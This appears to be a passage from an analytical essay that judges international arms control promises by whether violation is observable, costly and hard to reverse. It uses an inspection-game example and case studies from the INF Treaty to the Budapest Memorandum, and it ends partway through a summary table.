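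The parties need separate assessments because the same wording can require very different things of each. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states took on its obligation to destroy nuclear weapons under the START treaty, and some of them may have lacked the money or technical knowledge to do so.

### An invented example

Suppose the missile government has scrapped its forty missiles and promised not to build, test or own any ground-launched missile with a range above 300 kilometres, and not to let companies on its territory do so. In return, its neighbour has cut its missile defences. The figures below are invented, and gains and losses are measured on the same scale.

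The government gains by cheating in secret if

(1 − p)G − pL − R > 0

where

- G is what it gains if nobody detects the work before the missiles are ready (100)
- L is what it loses if others catch it (60)
- R is the cost of rebuilding, which it pays either way (10)
- p is the chance that others detect the work before it is finished

The value of p depends on the monthly detection rate, h, and the reversal time in months, T:

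p = 1 − e<sup>−hT</sup>

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and e<sup>−hT</sup> is the chance that the work goes unnoticed from start to finish. With a detection rate of 0.05 a month and a reversal time of 24 months, p is about 0.70. The government then has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100, an average gain of 30, and a 70 per cent chance of losing 60, an average loss of 42. Subtracting another 10 for rebuilding makes cheating worth about −22, so the government keeps its promise.

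The next table weakens one test at a time and leaves the other figures unchanged.

| | Chance of detection | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The promise passes all three tests | 70% | −22 |
| Nobody can see a violation (h = 0) | 0% | 90 |
| Nobody imposes a loss (L = 0) | 70% | 20 |
| Reversal is quick and free (T = 2, R = 0) | 10% | 85 |

The promise in this example holds only if it passes all three tests. Removing the penalty does the least damage because, under the model's assumptions, a government caught rebuilding its missiles never gets them but has still paid for the work. The table also shows that the benefit of a long reversal time depends on observability. If nobody is watching, a government that needs twenty years to rebuild runs no more risk of detection than one that needs two months.

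The calculation is a simple *inspection game*. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines this as a model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may have an interest in violating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition without a rebuilding cost. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below G ÷ (G + L), or 62.5 per cent here. The rebuilding cost lowers this threshold to about 56 per cent.

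### If the government leaves openly

Detection matters much less if the government announces its withdrawal. The penalty may also be smaller, since withdrawal can be lawful. The neighbour now needs to know whether it can restore its defences before the missiles are ready.

Suppose the agreement requires three months' notice of withdrawal, the government can rebuild its missiles in two months once the notice ends, and the neighbour needs 18 months from the announcement to restore its defences. The missiles are ready after five months, so the government has 18 − (3 + 2) = 13 months to make demands of a neighbour that cannot protect itself. If rebuilding takes 24 months, the missiles are not ready until month 27 and the government has no head start.

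This assumes that the government waits for the notice to end before it starts work. It could instead work in secret for 21 months, announce its withdrawal and finish the missiles during the notice period. It would have about a 35 per cent chance of reaching the announcement undetected, and would then be 15 months ahead of its neighbour. A long reversal time therefore protects the neighbour much less against withdrawal if the neighbour would miss work that began before the announcement.

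### What would change the verdict

The result of −22 means little unless the reader knows how large an error in the figures would reverse it. The next table therefore changes one figure at a time.

| | Assumed value | Secret cheating pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if undetected (G) | 100 | above 172 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 60 | below 29 |
| Monthly detection rate (h) | 5% | below 3.4% |
| Reversal time (T) | 24 months | below 16.5 months |
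| Cost of rebuilding (R) | 10 | no value reverses the verdict |

The neighbour can watch for changes that affect each threshold. The detection rate might fall if inspectors lost access to a test site, and the penalty might shrink if a large trading partner said it would not join sanctions. The reversal time would fall if the government rehired its missile engineers. A new enemy on another border could make the missiles worth much more to the government.

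Small changes can also add up. If the gain were 120, the loss 50 and the detection rate 4 per cent, none of these figures would cross its own threshold, but cheating would be worth about 5. Nobody knows the detection rate of a real inspection system this precisely, so the calculation is more useful for finding which assumption the verdict depends on than for the number it produces.

### What the calculation leaves out

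The assumption that detection stops the prohibited work probably matters most. A government may continue after it is caught, and other governments may not have time to catch up. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) deals with this by setting a *critical time* within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. American officials used a similar standard in the late 1970s, when Congress required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Carter administration took this to mean that the United States could identify significant evasion attempts in time to respond effectively.

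In the example, the neighbour needs 18 months to restore its defences and the missiles take 24, so it has to notice the work within the first six months. The chance of that is only about 26 per cent. A later discovery would still bring some penalties and shorten the head start, so treating it as no better than none is too pessimistic. On that assumption, cheating would be worth about 49 and the neighbour should not rely on the promise. The neighbour could improve its position a good deal by restoring its defences faster, even without better inspectors.

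The government can also choose how much to cheat. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* models a state that gains more by cheating more but is also more likely to be caught. Suppose the missile government could rebuild ten missiles instead of forty, and this halved its gain to 50 but cut the monthly detection rate to 1 per cent. Cheating would then be worth about 17. A promise can therefore deter a large violation without deterring a small one, so the assessment should cover the violation the government would find most attractive as well as the most alarming one.

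The constant detection rate is another simplification, because people who want to cheat learn how inspectors work. In Avenhaus's model of public transport in Munich, passengers buy tickets if the chance of a check is high enough compared with the fare and the fine. The city's figures roughly fitted the model, but the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost, partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised them in time.

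The formula also ignores false alarms. If an honest government had a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly accused and losing the full 60, it would lose 18 on average while keeping its promise, and its advantage from honesty would shrink from 22 to 4. Avenhaus shows that if false alarms also harm the inspector, an inspector who is sure that a state is complying would rather not inspect, and a state that expects no inspection would rather cheat. In his model, the state then cheats some of the time. The inspector can prevent this by committing in advance to a strict enough inspection policy, provided the state believes the commitment.

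Finally, the formula treats the government as one person who weighs every gain and loss on the same scale. It is of little use for judging a ruler who puts his own survival above everything else.

### Do states usually mean to comply?

Chayes and Chayes think calculations like this one direct attention to the wrong problem. In their view, states rarely break a treaty on purpose, and most apparent violations have other causes, such as unclear wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of certain chemicals that damage it. Most of the rest were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

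Chayes and Chayes, who take the *managerial* view of compliance, give several reasons for expecting states to comply. Officials do not have time to keep weighing the pros and cons of every treaty, so they tend to follow the existing rules. Governments also spend years negotiating treaties that suit their interests, and many of the people involved feel obliged to obey the law. When problems arise, Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, practical help, openness and persuasion. A government that has to keep explaining itself may run out of excuses and have to either comply or openly defy the treaty, as happened over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

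The evidence that states generally comply with their commitments is thinner than the idea's influence might suggest. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can measure how often states comply overall. They ask, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore offer a general tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. They also cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two centuries of American foreign policy in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. This may mean that the United States usually keeps its word, or that it rarely makes inconvenient commitments.

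The managerial explanations also fit some treaties badly. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clearly worded, and its members have not disagreed about what it means. They had enough time to meet their targets, and governments with greater political capacity were no better at complying.

The managerial view is most useful for promises that require a government to change what other people do. To cut sulphur pollution, a government has to write and enforce regulations and get power stations and drivers to change. The third step of the assessment should therefore ask whether each party is able to comply, and should not treat every breach as evidence of bad faith. But Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Similarly, the government in the missile example does not need expertise or foreign aid to leave its factory closed.

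### Shallow promises

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a different explanation for high compliance. It imagines a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply with most treaties because they avoid signing difficult ones.

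Downs and colleagues measure the *depth* of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. On their *enforcement* view of compliance, a shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states have little reason to cheat, but deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so need stronger threats to deter it. In their model of trade, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut these by 5 per cent holds if each country threatens two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

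Their examples from arms control suggest that some famous treaties were shallow. SALT I mostly froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade agreements became steadily more demanding, and their enforcement grew stronger as well. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto a ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The WTO made the authorisation of sanctions almost automatic.

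The INF Treaty and START are hard for the theory to explain because they required deep cuts without formal provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts look deep only in comparison with what the old Soviet political system would have done, and that system no longer existed. That explanation suits START better than the INF Treaty, which dates from 1987. A general weakness of the theory is that its defenders can always call a well-kept treaty shallow, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without it.

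Downs and colleagues argue more convincingly that many violations are deliberate. They cite research which found that Japan broke the Washington naval limits seriously and often secretly, and that its cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, which unclear wording cannot explain. But their most dramatic example, the battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

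A 1978 rule on oil tankers did much better on all three tests than an earlier one. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they could not easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean, and the limits had only modest effects. In 1978 they agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water on new tankers, so that it would not mix with oil, and almost all owners complied. Both sides of the dispute claim this success. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the tanks were easy to check, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Each account explains part of the result. The tanks were also built into the ship, so an owner could not easily go back to the old design.

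In the missile example, a shallow promise is one with a small G. If the missiles were worth only 8 to the government, it would not spend 10 to rebuild them, even if nobody was watching and nobody would punish it. Twenty years of perfect compliance would then give its neighbour little evidence of what the government would do if the missiles became worth 100. A government's record is better evidence if it includes promises that were about as inconvenient to keep as the new one.

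### Promises that enforce themselves

Some promises need no outside enforcement because the promiser would gain nothing by breaking them. If two countries agree on a radio frequency for distress calls between their ships, neither benefits from secretly using another. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. Similarly, a government may promise to give up a weapon it no longer wants. Economists also call agreements self-enforcing when each side complies for fear of losing the other's cooperation, but those agreements pass the test of violation cost.

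A state may therefore keep a promise that fails all three tests. With h, L, T and R all at zero, the formula reduces to G, and the government has no reason to cheat if the missiles would be more trouble than they were worth. But others have little protection if the state's interests change. Before relying on such a promise, they need reason to think the state's interests will stay the same for at least as long as they would need to respond to a change.

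Negotiators can also make a promise more reliable by addressing a state's reasons for breaking it. Chayes and Chayes argue that widespread violation usually indicates that the original bargain did not suit the states bound by it. If a government wants missiles because it fears an attack from the south, a settlement there might do more to make its promise credible than another team of inspectors.

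### Strict promises and reluctant signatories

Stricter terms can make a promise more reliable and also discourage states from making it. In the example, raising the penalty from 60 to 100 would reduce the value of cheating from −22 to −50. But if an honest government still had a 30 per cent chance of being wrongly punished, its expected loss would rise from 18 to 30. A government that expected to gain 25 from the agreement would sign under the lower penalty and stay out under the higher one. More accurate inspections would avoid this problem, but, as Coe and Vaynman showed, a state may refuse them for security reasons. If a temporary breach would do little lasting harm, an escape clause can persuade some reluctant states to join.

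Downs and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to restrict an agreement to the states least likely to need to break it. Those members could then accept deeper commitments and enforce them. This might explain why many demanding agreements have few members, but Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states have to choose between deep commitments and broad membership.

The ozone agreements support starting with a weaker agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research and the exchange of information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. Judged only by the three tests, the 1985 convention offered almost nothing to rely on. Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol's early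 targets required very deep cuts either, and cite research suggesting that polluters were already prepared to make them. Even so, the weak 1985 convention did not prevent a much stricter agreement five years later.

States also have to want an agreement before its terms matter. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders of the major powers did not think the lack of arms control did enough harm to worry about. He adds that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow had to worry that if they seemed too eager, the other side would demand concessions on something else. An American official, for example, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a nuclear agreement, however reliable the agreement might be.

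## Six arms control agreements assessed

Anyone who knows that a promise failed can find weaknesses in it, so a fair assessment of the three tests starts from what outsiders could have known when each agreement was made. The texts of the agreements and the doubts voiced at the time help establish this. The six agreements range from a treaty that posted inspectors outside missile factories to an exchange of televised speeches.

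### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on the decline of arms control, traces the idea to 1981, when Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose a complete ban, partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev's government unexpectedly accepted six years later.

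At first, each side could easily check that the other was complying with the ban. It covered every missile in the range, so a single confirmed one would prove a violation. Inspectors counted the stocks, watched crews burn or blow up the missiles, and could return to declared sites at short notice. American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Mayhew and colleagues say procedures of this kind gave credible assurance that neither side could reuse what it had eliminated. But a careful reader could have found two weaknesses in the treaty in 1987. It provided for inspections only until 2001, and it let both countries keep cruise missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft and test them from fixed launchers on land.

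A Soviet violation would have been costly at the time, because it would have given the United States a reason to bring back its Pershing II missiles, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. That penalty depended on European governments, which had faced mass protests over the missiles and might not have taken them back. The United States had less to fear from breaking the agreement itself, since the banned Soviet missiles could reach its allies but not Washington.

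Reversal was moderately hard for both sides. They had lost the missiles and launchers but could keep the warheads and guidance systems. Ballistic missiles would have taken years to replace, and ground-launched cruise missiles less time, because each navy already had something similar. The treaty looked reliable on the three tests until 2001 and less so afterwards.

The INF Treaty held for about two decades. Then Russia developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles, and then over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked illegal alone, but together they pointed to a mobile missile with a banned range. The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, and by 2017 Russia was deploying the missile.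 Russia said that its range was 480 kilometres and that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, once over more than 1,200 kilometres, which, if true, contradicts the range Russia gave.

The United States detected the violation without inspectors, but for years it did little more than put two Russian companies on a trade blacklist and begin research on a missile of its own. In August 2019 it left the treaty, which also freed Russia from the ban. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, treats the violation as the reason for leaving and as part of a long record of cheating by Moscow. (David Trachtenberg is a former Pentagon official, not the historian who studied audience costs.) Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated, but suggests that it may have come to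 see the treaty as unbalanced. China and other countries near Russia were free to build such missiles, and Russian leaders had been complaining about this since at least 2007. If Russia no longer wanted the treaty, the US withdrawal was hardly a penalty.

Soon afterwards, the United States tested a missile from a naval launcher of the type Russia had complained about. But the US army did not receive its first battery of such launchers until late 2022, so the reversal took much longer than the quick test suggested.

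### New START

New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's end, gives the other limits as 700 deployed launchers and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers combined. The two governments exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which no satellite can do. Each side could therefore observe the other's compliance well.

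The treaty did less well on the other two tests. It set no penalty for violations, so a violator would mainly lose the other side's compliance and the information that came with it. Either country could also reverse its reductions quickly, because the limits covered deployed warheads and let both countries keep thousands in storage. The Federation of American Scientists describes what the United States could add to its deployed forces.

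| US force | Warheads it could add | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 in theory | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Slowly; reloading 50 empty silos alone would take several years |

Russia could add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200–300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. In 2010 an assessor should have concluded that each side would be able to see whether the other was complying, but that both would comply only while it suited them.

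Compliance with New START became harder to observe after the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was "suspending" its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted Britain and France included in any future talks. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States responded by doing the same, which was almost the only penalty Russia faced.

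The limits outlasted the inspections. The State Department found that Russia had breached its duties to share information, but saw no large-scale activity above the limits. Its report on 2024 said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. American intelligence agencies had to make that judgement without inspections, and were much less certain than before. Both countries had also planned their new weapons assuming the limits would stay, so they gave up little by keeping to them.

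In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials said they wanted a better treaty that covered all Russian nuclear weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal. China answered that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut first.

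The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, notes that they announced no concrete agreement on arms control. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) says that no negotiations are under way in any format. It adds that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

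Only Lavrov's conditional pledge remains, and it is much weaker than the treaty. Nobody inspects Russia's compliance, and by dropping the pledge Russia would lose only American restraint, which Washington has not promised. The two sides may also differ in how fast they can reverse course. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States started adding warheads.

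### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

For the Soviet Union, the promise failed all three tests. Foreigners could not visit its laboratories, no Soviet newspaper would expose a secret programme, and its Security Council veto protected it from any formal penalty. A state can also rebuild germ weapons quickly, because a plant that makes vaccines or pesticides can grow anthrax, and a small frozen sample is enough to start production.

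The American promise looked only a little better. A free press and Congress made a large programme harder to hide, but other governments had no right to check. The promise was fairly safe because the United States had already given up the weapons it covered. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that these weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons and might give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing.

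The United States destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents, expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drugs enterprise. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. It was probably the largest biological weapons programme ever.

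Outsiders had one good chance to notice the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Firm evidence came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted to the programme in 1992. By then the violation had lasted nearly twenty years and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

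Poor observability also hurt the state that complied. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Soviet officials who thought the Americans were cheating could justify cheating themselves, and the United States had given them no way to check. Perkovich writes that Russia did not fully comply with the convention either. After 1992 it let British and American experts into some civilian sites but kept them out of its military biological laboratories.

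### The Iran nuclear deal

In the July 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, European governments and the United Nations lifted sanctions in return. The three tests gave very different results for Iran's promises and those of the United States.

Iran's side of the 2015 nuclear deal was highly observable. IAEA inspectors had cameras, seals and regular access at its declared sites, and a procedure for demanding access elsewhere. Violation also looked costly, because any participating government could bring back the UN sanctions through *snapback*, a procedure that no veto could block.

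Some of Iran's steps were harder to reverse than others. The agreement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, capped the centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant at 5,060 for ten years. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors confirmed that Iran got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and halted enrichment at the underground Fordow site. Most of the uranium went abroad, so Iran could replace it only by enriching more. But many of the centrifuges went into storage. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* counts about 2,000 from Fordow that Iran kept at Natanz under IAEA monitoring.

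The most permanent step was at Arak, where an unfinished reactor could have produced plutonium. The deal's technical annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to fill the openings in the reactor vessel with concrete. But Iran had hedged by secretly buying spare tubes like those it filled, its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in 2019. Overall, American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to get enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

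The United States promised to stop applying sanctions. Everyone could see whether it did, but Iran had little protection against a violation or a reversal. Congress had not repealed the laws behind the sanctions, so the president suspended them by signing waivers every few months, and the next president could stop signing. The deal required what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the "sanction infrastructure" to stay in place in case Iran cheated, which left it just as ready for use if Iran complied. The deal also set no penalty for an American exit to match snapback.

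It was already clear during the talks that a later president could easily reverse the Iran nuclear deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when, as Perkovich notes, Iran was complying. The United States restored all its sanctions within 180 days. European governments wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their companies would not risk losing access to American banks, and most left. Perkovich writes that many governments now doubt whether the United States can be trusted in negotiations. That loss is real but slow and diffuse. The United States also lost one specific right, to trigger snapback, the restoration of UN sanctions on Iran. When it tried to do so in 2020, nearly all the other members of the Security Council replied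 that a country outside the deal could not.

Iran kept complying for about a year and then began to exceed the limits one after another. In April 2021, less than two years after first breaking them, it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material. It resumed restricted work fastest where it had kept the machines and the people who ran them. The Arak reactor, by contrast, was still unfinished when Israel bombed it that month.

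Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted, and United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. They include an arms embargo, asset freezes, and bans on enrichment and some missile work, according to Nichols (2025) in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*. Iran disputes their validity. IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports that its foreign minister argued the three European countries had in effect left the deal through their conduct, as the United States had done openly, and so had lost the right to use the procedure.

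Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it came ten weeks after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and by then outsiders could observe much less of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA had stopped inspections when the attacks began on 13 June, and it withdrew its inspectors after the fighting ended. On 9 September 2025 it agreed with Iran in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran planned to suspend this agreement in response to the sanctions, and in November Iran ended it. A penalty can therefore make compliance harder to observe if the violator controls inspectors' access.

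Inspectors returned for a time to many of the sites that the bombing had missed, as IAEA (2025) told its board that November. Another war began in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. The highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian text of the agency's report, rightly stresses that none of this proves that Iran has diverted material to weapons, but the agency cannot rule out diversion either.

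### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it.

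Ukraine's promise to give up its nuclear warheads was easy to observe because Russia received and counted them. Breaking it would have been costly for a poor country that needed Western aid and Russian fuel. Reversal would have been very hard once the last warhead left in 1996, because Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and building one would probably have taken years.

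Russia's promise also did well on observability, since an invasion is easy to see, but it did badly on the other two criteria. The memorandum set no penalty for a violation. It committed the signatories to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council only in response to aggression involving nuclear weapons, and Russia had a veto there anyway. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want to imply that the United States would fight. The promise also required Russia to give up no military capability, so its army was as able to invade after the signing as before.

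Russian troops seized Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014, and Moscow annexed the peninsula nineteen days later. The soldiers wore no insignia, and Putin at first denied that they were Russian, but few governments doubted that they were. Ukraine requested consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia did not take part. Russian officials later claimed that they had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which the text plainly contradicts. The Western sanctions of 2014 hurt Russia, but not enough to prevent the full-scale invasion of 2022.

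People still argue about what Ukraine gave up. Some say it never had a nuclear arsenal, because Moscow commanded the officers in charge of the weapons and held the launch codes. Ukraine could not have fired the missiles, and it lacked the facilities to maintain the warheads as they aged. The historian Mariana Budjeryn and others reply that the warheads were on Ukrainian soil, guarded by troops who had mostly sworn loyalty to Ukraine, and that Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. Given time, they argue, Ukraine might have established control of the weapons.

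The second view seems closer to the truth about what was technically possible, but not about what was politically realistic. Washington and Moscow would have opposed any Ukrainian attempt to take control, and Ukraine's economy was collapsing. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons as the only reliable deterrent against Russia. His critics answered that trying to keep them could provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Nobody can know who would have been right. The dispute matters less than it seems for the test of reversal, because even if Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent, it gave up the chance to build one and could not get that chance back.

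The memorandum's record is also more mixed than the Ukrainian case suggests. Kazakhstan and Belarus received nearly identical assurances on the same day, and Russia has not invaded either. Russia would have faced equally small penalties for breaking those promises, so it treated Ukraine differently because of what it stood to gain.

### The initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do something similar. Gorbachev replied eight days later with matching promises, and Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

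These promises had no treaty, inspections or penalties behind them. Bush had chosen speeches because negotiations would have taken years, and he feared what might happen to thousands of small nuclear weapons scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union. Outsiders could follow some of the American withdrawals, since allied governments would notice weapons leaving their territory, but they could see much less on the Soviet side. Some steps, such as dismantling artillery shells, would take years to reverse. Others could be reversed more quickly. The naval weapons could go back to sea from storage, and the Federation of American Scientists' figures imply that the United States could still return many of its bombers to nuclear duty within days or weeks.

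Even so, both governments did most of what they had said they would do. The United States removed about 500 naval weapons and destroyed some 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, finishing in 2003. It never put its bombers back on permanent alert. Moscow brought its short-range weapons back from the other Soviet republics by mid-1992, and the new governments there could confirm the withdrawal.

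The fate of the weapons inside Russia is much less certain. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 run from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000, a gap several times larger than the 1,000 to 2,000 short-range weapons Russia probably has now. Russian officials have claimed cuts of about three-quarters, but nobody can check that without knowing the original total. In 2004 American officials said that Russia had not carried out all its promises about ground forces. Moscow replied that these had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. A large reduction clearly took place, though many of the weapons were old and Russia might have scrapped them anyway.

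The promises most likely succeeded because they were close to self-enforcing. American generals had little use for nuclear artillery once Soviet troops were leaving central Europe, and Moscow had every reason to collect its warheads before the republics became fully independent. The initiatives may have helped by letting each side move quickly without looking weak. The restraint may weaken as the reasons for it disappear. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, which would undo part of what Bush announced.

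### Penalties that never came and steps that nobody could return

Detection seldom failed. Of these violations, only the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden, and even then Washington accused Moscow twelve years before Moscow confessed. Governments knew about the 9M729, the seizure of Crimea and the closed missile bases, but mostly responded late or mildly, as Iklé had warned in 1961. They often had respectable reasons. Punishing Russia over the missile might have ended a treaty that still limited other weapons, and punishing it over Crimea meant paying more for gas.

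Iran and Ukraine gave up things they could not quickly recover in return for things the other side could take back at once. Iran was in a worse position because it had to complete its main steps before any sanctions were lifted. Ukraine reduced the risk in part of its bargain by giving up its warheads in batches as Russia sent fuel for its nuclear power stations, so neither got far ahead of the other. But that method works only for goods that one side can hand over, so in 1995 it could secure fuel but not Russia's respect for Ukraine's borders over the next twenty years. A state in this position needs some other protection, such as an ally's binding guarantee, or should keep back part of what it is giving up.

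Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for governments without rival parties, independent organisations or a free press. A state dealing with Moscow would therefore want better inspections, and one dealing with Washington would want stronger deterrents to withdrawal. These are only tendencies, however. Russia openly invaded Ukraine in 2022 and publicly suspended New START.

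The table rates each promise as it stood at signing.

| Promise | Observable? | Costly to violate? | Hard to reverse? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty: both parties | Yes until 2001, then partly | Partly | Partly | Both destroyed their missiles; Russia later built a banned one; the United States left in 2019 |
| New START: both parties | Yes | Weakly | No | Limits largely held; Russia suspended in 2023; expired in 2026 |
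| Biological weapons: United States | Partly | Weakly | No | Ended its programme |
| Biological weapons: Soviet Union | No | No | No | Secretly expanded its programme |
| Iran deal: Iran | Yes | Yes | Partly | Complied until 2019, then went well past the limits |
| Iran deal: United States | Yes | Weakly | No | Left in 2018 |
| Budapest: Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gave up the weapons |
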